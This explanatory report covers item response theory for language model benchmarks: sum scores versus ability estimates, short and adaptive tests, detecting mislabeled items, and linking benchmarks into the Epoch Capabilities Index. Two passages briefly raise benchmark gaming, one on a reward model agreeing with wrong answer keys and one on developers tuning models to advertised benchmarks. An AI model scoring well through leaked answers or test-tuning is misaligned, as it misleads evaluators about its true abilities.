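Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, defend scoring by number correct even when items differ in discrimination. They rely on a result Grayson proved in 1988, which holds for the two-parameter and three-parameter formulas and for many others in which the chance of success never falls as ability rises. If we group test-takers by number correct, higher-scoring groups have higher average ability, and the share of test-takers above any ability threshold is at least as large in a higher-scoring group. Individual exceptions such as model C are still possible.

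The usual argument for a weighted estimate assumes that the analyst knows the shape of every item's curve and the exact item parameters. In practice both are uncertain, and errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it. Sijtsma and colleagues simulated test-takers with known abilities and compared how well the number correct and the IRT estimate correlated with those abilities. They varied the item parameters, sample size and test length, with 100 simulated datasets for each condition. The number correct had the higher correlation in many conditions, even when the two-parameter formula had generated the data. When the true curves were not logistic, its correlation was often much higher.

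This is a serious argument for keeping percent correct when a few dozen language models have all answered the same benchmark, since discriminations estimated from so few models will be noisy. But Sijtsma and colleagues limit their argument to tests that give everyone the same items.

### Models that took different items

Percent correct can hide a difference in ability when models answer different items, and evaluators rarely test every model on everything. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example in which one system has an ability of 2 and takes only items of difficulty 1, while another has an ability of −0.5 and takes only items of difficulty −1.5. Each system is one unit above its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both should score about 73%, although their abilities differ by 2.5 units. A likelihood-based estimate can still separate the two abilities if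 other systems have answered both sets of items, because their results show which set is harder.

Kang simulated this problem in four invented settings, with 8 to 12 systems in each, and used rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the true ranking. A correlation of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Setting | Share of results available | Range of item difficulty | Simple averaging | Two-parameter formula |
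|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the security setting, some products faced mostly simple attacks such as port scans, while others faced mostly ransomware and state-sponsored hackers. Ranking the products by average score put the third-best product first and the second-best fifth.

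Kang then tested 150 combinations, varying the share of missing results from 0% to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5. When the gaps depended on item difficulty, some systems faced mainly easy items and others mainly hard ones. The rank correlation for averaging then fell as low as 0.24, while the mean correlation for the two-parameter formula never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the correlation for averaging never fell below 0.77.

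The near-perfect results for IRT are less informative than the failures of averaging. As Kang acknowledges, the two-parameter formula generated the data, so the simulation favors a method that fits that formula and does not show that real evaluations behave the same way. Each system also had at least 100 trials on every item it took, while most language model benchmarks record one. Which results were missing depended on item difficulty, which the formula takes into account. If developers instead withhold results because their models did badly, the remaining answers will be a biased sample and will bias the ability estimates.

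### Scores near 0% and 100%

Even when every model takes the same items, equal gains in percent correct can correspond to different gains in ability. Under the Rasch formula, if all the items have the same difficulty *b*, a model that answers a proportion *p* of them correctly has an estimated ability of *b* + ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The table shows how much a gain of two percentage points raises estimated ability.

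| Change in score | Change in estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 0.08 |
| 80% to 82% | 0.13 |
| 90% to 92% | 0.25 |
| 96% to 98% | 0.71 |
| 98% to 100% | No finite value |

Going from 96% to 98% halves the number of failures and is a rise of 0.71 on this scale, almost nine times the rise from 50% to 52%. The scale is symmetrical, so going from 2% to 4% is also a rise of 0.71. On a benchmark with both easy and hard items, the relationship between ability and percent correct is closer to a straight line in the middle of the range but still bends at the ends. A harm estimate that rises by a fixed amount for each percentage point will therefore behave very differently from one that rises by a fixed amount for each unit of ability.

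Stretching the scale adds no evidence, because it stretches the error bars too. On 200 items, the step from 96% to 98% is about 1.2 standard errors, whether the analyst measures it in percentage points or units of ability.

Choosing better items does provide new evidence. Hofmann and colleagues tested the language model OLMo2-7B throughout its training, using 500 HellaSwag items at a time. Over the last 30% of training, its accuracy on random items fluctuated around a constant value, while its ability estimated from items matched to its level kept rising. Matching the items accounts for part of this difference. Across their experiments with 500 items, the average rank correlation between training progress and measured performance was 0.79 for accuracy on random items, 0.85 for ability on random items, and 0.88 for ability on matched items. With only 10 items, the correlations were 0.47, 0.48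 and 0.76, so nearly all the gain came from matching.

The matching stops working above the level of the models used for calibration. Items that none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates don't show which would be hardest for a stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the item parameters regularly.

### Two definitions of capability

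In *Position*, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue that percent correct and ability are based on different definitions of capability, and that evaluators should state which one they are using. Percent correct belongs to *classical test theory*, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and defines capability as a model's average performance on a certain kind of question. IRT defines capability as a hidden quantity that produces the answers, and the meaning of that quantity comes from the fitted formula. Jo and Wilson don't consider either definition the correct one, but they warn against comparing scores based on different definitions.

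To show that the choice between ability and accuracy matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 rewordings of each question. They estimated ability with an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the model's performance so far. Ability and accuracy mostly ranked the models the same way, but ability separated some models that accuracy could not, and did so with fewer questions. One model was as accurate at recognizing sarcasm as at judging whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its ability was lower on sarcasm. Jo and Wilson explain that the word questions were harder. That difficulty is relative to these seven models, so the result describes the model's standing among them as much as its skill.

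Two methods that rate each model on a list of skills gave different results for social reasoning. One counted bad film recommendations against a model's social reasoning. The other allowed for missing world knowledge and produced markedly higher social reasoning scores from the same answers.

Neither definition accounts for a model's sensitivity to wording. Accuracy on the original questions differed from average accuracy on the reworded versions by up to 15 percentage points, and which was higher depended on the model and the task. Both theories in their standard form treat errors caused by wording as random noise.

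The main advantage of percent correct is its direct meaning. If a benchmark is a fair sample of the tasks that attackers need done, a score of 60% suggests that the model can do about 60% of those tasks. Adding other models to the study also doesn't change the score. However, percent correct relies on more assumptions than it appears to. The psychometrician Benjamin Wright argued that people who treat raw scores as sufficient for making decisions implicitly assume the Rasch model. Sijtsma and colleagues reply that classical test theory allows every item to measure something different, and that the value of a sum score ultimately depends on how well it predicts events that matter in practice.

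One argument for using ability is that it can predict better than accuracy. Hofmann and colleagues used performance on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that targets the same capability. With 100 random items, predictions from accuracy were off by an average of 16.9 places, compared with 10.6 for ability. They ranked the models on the second benchmark by accuracy, so the comparison did not favor ability. With 500 matched items, predictions from ability were off by 8.3 places, slightly better than the 9.1 for accuracy on the whole benchmark. The matched items also included far fewer with wrong answer keys, about one per 100 tests of 100 items, compared with about 75 for random items.

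However, weighting items by discrimination can discount a skill that matters for harm estimates. An item discriminates well when models that succeed on it also tend to succeed on the rest of the benchmark. If one hacking task requires an unusual skill that the other tasks don't, the two-parameter formula will tend to give it a low weight, even if that skill is the one attackers lack. Percent correct would count it the same as any other task.

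Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks should above all predict real outcomes, such as safety incidents. They agree that defining capability clearly does not replace predicting outcomes, but argue that it helps evaluators understand what they are predicting.

An analyst can also convert ability back into an expected percent correct for any calibrated set of tasks. Suppose the tasks attackers need have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. Models A and B both scored 60% on the five-item test, but their estimated abilities imply success rates on these tasks of 11% for A and 38% for B. Within one standard error of each ability estimate, the rate ranges from 3% to 33% for A and from 16% to 67% for B.

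## What have question-level studies of language models found?

Most researchers who fit IRT to language models' answers want to make testing cheaper. *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, where testing 30 models on 13 tasks took about $38,000 in fees and 19,500 hours of graphics processor time. If most items add little information about a model's ability, a small selection could replace the whole suite. *Efficiently Measuring the Cognitive Ability of LLMs* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed choosing each question according to the model's earlier answers, as some human exams do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) instead used a similar fit to find questions with wrong answer keys.

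The table summarizes the main studies. Item parameters estimated from one group of models may not fit other models, so the best test of a calibration uses models that were left out of it.

| Study | Calibrated on | Items | Formula | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | About 125,000 students | 3,041 | Three-parameter | 6 language models |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 models | Six benchmarks | Two-parameter | 6 new models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training |
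| *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* | 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark | 9,417 in five benchmarks | Three-parameter | 386 to 521 new models per benchmark |
| Liao and colleagues | 70 models | Five benchmarks | Two-parameter, with a general ability and an adjustment for each benchmark | Random subsets of items |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 models | 41,871 in 11 benchmarks | Four-parameter | Held-back answers from the same models |
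| Land and Bikel | 114 models | 20,986 in seven benchmarks | Four-parameter | Held-back answers from the same models, and separate judgments of the answer keys |

### Short tests that recover full scores

In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues released tinyBenchmarks, which uses clustering to cut each benchmark to about 100 items. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 items, it removed 99% of the work with almost no loss of quality, according to Liao and colleagues. Maia Polo and colleagues also supplied a way to turn a short test into an estimate of the full score:

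1. Fit the item parameters to models that have answered the whole benchmark.
2. Give a new model only the selected items, and estimate its ability from the answers.
3. Use that ability to calculate the model's chance of solving each remaining item.
4. Average the actual results and the calculated chances over the whole benchmark.

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 items selected from a 1,000-item benchmark, and its estimated ability implies an average success rate of 64% on the other 900, or 576 correct answers. Its estimated full score is (70 + 576)/1,000, or 64.6%.

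In 2025 Alex Kipnis and colleagues followed with metabench, which also gives every model the same short test. They searched repeatedly for a stable subset of items and kept an average of 143 from each of six benchmarks.

Short tests can work partly because many items barely separate the models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which introduced the ATLAS method, discarded items that more than 95% of models solved and items whose results hardly correlated with the total score. This left only 5,600 of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag, but 1,306 of the 1,319 in the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. In Land and Bikel's data, all the text-generating models gave the same answer on 1,685 of the 20,986 items, so those items could not separate them.

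An item can also discriminate sharply at the wrong ability level. When Zhou and colleagues ranked their 11 benchmarks, GSM8K came second for average discrimination but last for average information, while GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, came last for discrimination but first for information. An evaluator who kept only the most discriminating items could therefore get a test that separates good models from poor ones but can't show which of the good ones is best. When Zhou and colleagues selected 1,000 items by discrimination alone, the stronger models all got practically the same score.

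The ATLAS paper tested how much careful selection helps by comparing the fixed subsets with 100 items drawn at random, using several hundred models not used in the calibration. The next table gives the average error in the estimated full score, in percentage points. All three methods used IRT to fill in the unanswered items.

| Benchmark | 100 random items | tinyBenchmarks (97 to 100 items) | metabench (items) |
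|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 (133) |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 (154) |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.0 (93) |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 (237) |
| ARC | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 (145) |

The random items did better than tinyBenchmarks on four of the five benchmarks. The main version of metabench beat the random items on three, but it used up to 237 items. Simple averaging without IRT is also hard to beat. If a model solves 80% of a benchmark, its percent correct on 100 random items will typically differ from its full score by about 3.2 points. Short tests recover full scores, but much of the reduction in length comes from ordinary sampling.

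Selecting questions has a clearer advantage over random sampling when the aim is to rank models. Hofmann and colleagues used both approaches to predict models' ranks on a second benchmark. The predictions were off by an average of 9.8 places with tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 with metabench, compared with 16.9 when they were based on accuracy on 100 random items.

Zhou and colleagues reported a larger gain. They chose the 1,000 most informative of their 41,871 items and compared the resulting ranking of seven strong models with a ranking based on people's preferences between models' replies. The rank correlation was 0.90, against 0.24 when they used every item. The selected items put 20 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the same order as the human ranking, compared with 13 for the full set. When the comparison included weaker models, selection raised the agreement only from 37 of 45 pairs to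 38. Zhou and colleagues also selected the items using answers from 12 models that included the ones they ranked, so the result does not show that the selection would work for a new model.

Liao and colleagues extended the approach to items with partial credit. Their method, LEGO-IRT, handles scores *y* between 0 and 1 by assuming that the log-odds, ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)], follow a bell curve whose center rises with ability. With 70 models and five benchmarks, it produced stable ability estimates from 3% of the items. Allowing for correlations between benchmarks or between scoring methods reduced the estimation error by up to 10%. Partial credit would suit a long hacking task in which a model completes some of the steps. But a score of exactly 0 has no finite log-odds, so the formula needs an adjustment for a model that completes no steps.

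If a small subset of a benchmark's questions can recover its full score, many of the questions are redundant, but the benchmark still may not measure anything important. A set of 10,000 questions about horoscopes could probably be shortened just as successfully, because models that know more about horoscopes would do better on both the short and long versions.

Score recovery is weak evidence that the IRT formula fits. The ATLAS paper checked the fit of rival methods with RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit for which values below 0.05 count as good and values above 0.10 as poor. It reports values between 364 and 647 for tinyBenchmarks, which estimates up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models. Values that large suggest that the calculation itself broke down, perhaps because there were too few models for so many abilities. Yet tinyBenchmarks estimated full scores to within 2 to 5 points.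 A recovered percent-correct score therefore provides very little evidence about θ, and an analyst who wants to base a harm estimate on θ needs other evidence.

### Choosing each item to fit the model

A fixed short test has to work for both weak and strong models, so every model gets some items that are far too easy or too hard for it. *Adaptive testing* avoids this by choosing each new item based on the current estimate of the model's ability. Exam boards have used it for years, for instance in the Graduate Record Examinations.

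Zhuang and colleagues tried adaptive testing on six chatbots in May 2023, with questions calibrated on students' answers from online learning platforms. They gave each chatbot no more than 20 questions, because in a simulation with 100 test-takers, adaptive testing had needed at most a fifth as many questions as random selection to reach the same accuracy. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, matched the median high-school student in mathematics. Those models are now obsolete, and the 107,674 mathematics students had answered fewer than two questions each on average, which is very little evidence for judging whether a wrong answer reflects a hard question or a weak student. Questions that are hard for students also may not be hard for language models. Later studies calibrated their questions on other language models.

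Suppose that in one round of an adaptive test, a model's current ability estimate is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.50, and four items remain.

| Item | Discrimination *a* | Difficulty *b* | Information at θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

The computer calculates each item's information and chooses item B, which has the most. Item C matches the model's ability exactly, but it discriminates too weakly to be useful. The model's estimated ability rises to 1.19 if it solves item B and falls to 0.86 if it fails. The standard error falls to 0.47 either way. The computer then recalculates the information from the remaining items. The most informative is the hard item D after a correct answer, or the easy item A after a wrong one. The test continues until it reaches a set length or the standard error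 is small enough.

Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, always picks the most informative item and stops after a fixed number of items. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items so that tests don't all rely on the same few questions. It gives each model at least 30 items, then stops when the standard error reaches a target or after 500 items.

The next table shows ATLAS results with a target standard error of 0.1. The ability errors are average differences from the ability estimated from all the items, on a scale from about −3 to 3. For the first three benchmarks, the random-item figures are calculated from the efficiency scores that *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports.

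| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Error in full score, ATLAS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3.2 |

ATLAS estimated ability at least as well as 100 random items on all five benchmarks while using fewer items, such as 41 of 5,600 on HellaSwag. But it was worse than the random items at estimating the full score on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and ARC. A likely reason is that adaptive testing mostly uses items near the model's level and has to predict the results on the others, whereas a random sample represents the whole benchmark. Evaluators who only want percent correct gain little accuracy from adaptive testing, although they still need fewer items.

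The standard errors were too small on some benchmarks. If the true standard error were 0.1, the average ability error would be about 0.08, but it was roughly twice that on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Some of the excess error may come from ATLAS using different estimation methods for the short and full tests. More items wouldn't necessarily have eliminated it. When the developers raised the target standard error to 0.3, the average HellaSwag test shrank from 41 items to 30, but the ability error rose only from 0.157 to 0.165.

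The ATLAS test models were a random tenth of the pool, so some were probably closely related to models used for calibration. In separate experiments, the developers held out whole model families or newer models, and concluded that the item parameters carried over to them reasonably well.

Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive testing also gives steadier results while a model is still in training. They added up the rises and falls in a model's measured performance during training and divided the total by the net gain, so a perfectly steady improvement would give a value of about 1. With 100 items, the value was 19.8 for accuracy on random items, 17.8 for ability on random items, 6.1 for ability on adaptively chosen items and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Critics had already noticed that IRT-based subsets could make results noisier and had written of a "false promise" of IRT. The comparison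 suggests that the noise came largely from using a fixed set of items. Metabench predicted models' ranks on a second benchmark almost as well as Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, did with the same number of items, but its results fluctuated about three times as much.

The number of items needed to measure a model's ability also depends on that ability. In one experiment with HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the typical gap between neighboring models on a public leaderboard. Testing OLMo1-7B took about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 halfway through.

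Raw scores on adaptive tests can't be compared directly between models. A weak and a strong model may each solve about half of their items, because the test selects items that each model has about an even chance of solving. Evaluators therefore have to report each model's estimated ability or convert it into an expected score on a common set of items. Different models also get mostly different questions, which helps when the subject is sensitive. In the ATLAS tests, two models typically had only 11% to 24% of their items in common, so a leaked test would reveal only a small part of the item bank.

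However, the savings from adaptive testing depend on a large bank of items and a large group of models that have already answered all of them. ATLAS calibrated each benchmark on more than 3,000 models. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often much smaller. A 30-item minimum would use most of CyBench's 40 hacking tasks, and too few models have published results for a calibration like ATLAS's. An adaptive procedure also can't make up for a shortage of difficult items.

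### Finding faulty items

An item's parameters can also reveal that something is wrong with it. If stronger models do worse than weaker ones, the two-parameter formula fits best with a negative discrimination. One of the mathematics questions that Zhuang and colleagues calibrated had a discrimination of −2.75, which means that the chance of success falls steeply as ability rises, though they presented it as an example of an item that barely separates students. Either the answer key or the estimate was wrong, and the estimate could easily be, because there were so few answers per student.

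Land and Bikel searched for such items systematically, with answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four of their seven benchmarks ask which of several replies to a user is best, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. They used the four-parameter formula, whose upper limit *d* should be close to 1 for a sound item. If *d* is 0, the formula becomes

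*P* = *c*[1 − σ(*a*(θ − *b*))]

which starts near *c* for weak models and falls towards zero as ability rises. This is the pattern that a wrong answer key produces. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove items with tied or invalid majority answers, and items on which all the text-generating models agree.
2. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which generally stronger models tend to do better.
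3. Hold those abilities constant and fit each of the 19,164 remaining items twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0.
4. Rank the items by how much better the second fit explains the answers than the first.

The fit with *d* = 0 was better for 874 items, about 5% of the total. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items the method did not flag. The next table shows the share of each method's most suspicious items that were mislabeled, leaving out the ambiguous ones.

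| How the items are ranked | Mislabeled, top 100 | Mislabeled, top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of *d* = 0 with *d* = 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low estimated *d* | 95% | 87% |
| Low discrimination in the two-parameter formula | 95% | 72.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

Counting how often the ten strongest models reject the answer key works nearly as well as the full method, so most of the signal comes from knowing which models are strong. The full method's advantage disappears with fewer models. When Land and Bikel reduced the group to 29 models, 90% of the top 100 items were mislabeled. With seven models it was 71%, slightly below the 75% for simple disagreement.

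These percentages measure agreement with another language model. Checking some 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 judged each answer key after reading strong models' arguments for and against it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving its answers out barely changed the ranking. Mistakes that strong models share are harder to rule out, because they could affect both the ranking and the judgments used to check the ranking. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes judged the key correct on ambiguous items.

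Many of the errors came from rules for generating labels automatically. One benchmark pairs a correct answer with a flawed one and varies the style, so it may mark a terse answer as better than a fuller one that most readers would prefer. The method flagged 32% of the items in that benchmark's hardest set of chat questions. In another case, the reply marked as best claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Other errors were copied from older benchmarks into newer ones. In the multiple-choice mathematics tests, by contrast, the method flagged fewer than 1% of items.

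IRT can't detect the most extreme cases, in which every model disagrees with the answer key. When all models get the same result on an item, their answers contain no information about its discrimination, so the item drops out before fitting. Land and Bikel had to manually inspect the 27 items on which every text-generating model disagreed with the key.

Researchers can also use the flagged items to check the models. Land and Bikel looked at six *reward models*, which developers train to score replies by how much people would like them. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect keys on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. Its answers alone cannot show which, but the wrong keys raised its score in either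 case.

Unusual parameters can simply reflect how hard a question is, though. Zhou and colleagues interpreted low values of *d* in GPQA-Diamond and TheoremQA, a set of questions that require mathematical and scientific theorems, as a sign of vague or badly designed questions. They interpreted unusually high guessing rates as a possible sign that the answers were in the models' training data. With only 12 models, however, a low *d* may just mean that an item was too hard for even the best of them, and a high guessing rate may mean that it was easy. When Zhou and colleagues refitted the parameters on random subsets of the items, the correlations between the new and original estimates ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

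Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 items in GPQA-Diamond, although experts had written and checked the questions. On these items, weak models guessed roughly at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. An incorrect answer key could produce this pattern, but so could a trap that only an expert would notice, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as a list for human review. Deleting them automatically would be especially risky in a test of dangerous knowledge, because it could remove questions that today's best models get wrong for lack of expertise. Those questions may be the ones that would show when a later model has acquired it.

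## How are different benchmarks put on one scale?

Short and adaptive tests make a benchmark cheaper to run, but it still becomes too easy as models improve. Tracking language models for several years therefore requires comparing results from benchmarks that share no questions, and few models have taken all of them. IRT makes this comparison possible through *linking*, which here means using the models that took two benchmarks to estimate how much harder one is than the other.

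Suppose we treat each benchmark as a single item with a discrimination of 1. Model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Under the logistic formula, X's ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units more difficult. Model Y took only the easy benchmark, model Z took only the hard one, and both scored 50%. Z's ability is therefore three units higher than Y's, although they never answered the same question.

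This works only if the shared models score in the middle range on both benchmarks. If X had scored 100% on the easy one, we would know only the minimum size of the gap. Errors also build up along a chain of benchmarks. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.3, a comparison across four links has a standard error of √4 × 0.3, or 0.6.

Exam boards often link tests through shared questions, because candidates may learn between sittings. A language model with fixed weights does not learn between tests, but its score depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and how long it can reason. If evaluators give the models that link two benchmarks better tools on one of them, that benchmark will look easier than it is.

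### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks in this way. They work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study. Their formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's latent ability (they call it capability), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a right or wrong answer.

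The dataset contained 1,324 scores for 179 models, enough to fill only 19% of a table of models by benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, which often used different tools and prompts for different models. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. The computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81, and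 GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

That rate does not depend heavily on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with some benchmarks randomly removed, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on others, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size.

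The spacing of the scale is less certain. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about equally well. The logistic curve gives extra weight to gains near 0% and 100%, which the straight line removes. The benchmark scores don't show which is right, so whether to include that weight is largely the analyst's choice.

### What benchmark averages leave out

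Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks have no published answers to individual questions. This let them cover a much wider range of tasks and difficulties than earlier IRT studies did, but it also had a drawback.

The slope α no longer has a single meaning. Suppose that a benchmark's items all have discrimination *a* and that their difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Averaging the item curves gives a benchmark curve with a slope of approximately

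α = *a*/√(1 + (*as*/1.7)²)

If *a* = 1.5 and all the items are equally difficult, α is also 1.5. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, α falls to 0.74, even though each item still has *a* = 1.5. Average scores therefore do not show whether a shallow slope comes from a wide range of good items, which can track progress for years, or from items that barely separate the models.

Overall benchmark scores also don't show how much evidence is behind them. A score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on CyBench's 40 hacking tasks, but only 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Least squares gives the two scores equal weight. If someone split MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them as separate benchmarks, its questions would get twice the weight without any new data, as Ho and colleagues point out. Without answers to individual questions, the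 analyst also cannot spot wrong answer keys or improbable patterns of answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses the same formula but fits it with Bayesian estimation instead of least squares, so each model now has a distribution of plausible values. The published index value is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

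Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the fit. Abilities and difficulties have flat priors from −50 to 50 on a provisional scale. The slopes have a shared prior whose spread the computer learns from the data, so a benchmark with few results borrows information from the others. A *beta distribution*, which covers the range from 0 to 1, describes how actual scores scatter around the predicted score μ. Its standard deviation is

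SD = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the noise level of the benchmark. If σ_b is 0.1, scores typically miss a prediction of 50% by about 10 percentage points and a prediction of 98% by about 3. A miss of 5 points is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range but counts heavily near the top, whereas least squares treats both alike. Because the computer estimates σ_b for each benchmark, noisy benchmarks also get less weight.

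The computer explores the possible values by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It converts each set it draws to the published scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*_Sonnet)/(*C*_GPT-5 − *C*_Sonnet)

These two anchor models have no error bars because they are fixed at 130 and 150 in every draw. Their abilities are as uncertain as those of other models, but that uncertainty is included in the other models' intervals. If the gap between the anchors were 10% larger on the provisional scale, and GPT-5 and the stronger models stayed where they were, a model at 162 would drop to about 160.9. All the models above GPT-5 would move closer to 150 by the same proportion, so their order would not change. Overlapping intervals can therefore exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is better.

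The next table gives values from the index's 2026 data, in which Epoch AI lists the models that set records.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
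| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Newer models have since passed these. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The data behind the table put GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Small shifts like this are normal, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. A harm estimate tied to an index value should therefore record which fit the value came from.

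A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. This rule keeps out models that the benchmarks measure poorly, but it could also delay an index value for a very strong new model that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark.

### How Anthropic has used an index

Anthropic used a version of the index in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. It combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

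Anthropic used the index to help judge whether AI was speeding up AI research. It plotted its best models' index values against time, fitted one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three dates it tried. The company nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the staff behind the advances, who said AI had not helped significantly. It acknowledges that it can't publish the details needed to support this.

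A ratio of slopes suits an arbitrary scale because changing the zero or the unit leaves it unchanged. But it still depends on the scale's spacing, so if the top is stretched relative to the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration. The method can also produce false positives. In simulations by Ho and colleagues in which progress never accelerated, a similar test detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

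In the system card, Anthropic estimated harm from hacking using tests separate from the index, including writing working attacks on the Firefox browser. It also ran 35 of the CyBench challenges, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that CyBench was no longer informative enough about leading models. Most of the benchmarks in the index were also below Mythos Preview's level, a milder form of the same problem that widened the error bars on the model's index value.

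### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI tells users that an index value is meaningful only in comparison with other values. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Converting points into an expected score on a familiar benchmark is one way to give them meaning. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

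| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

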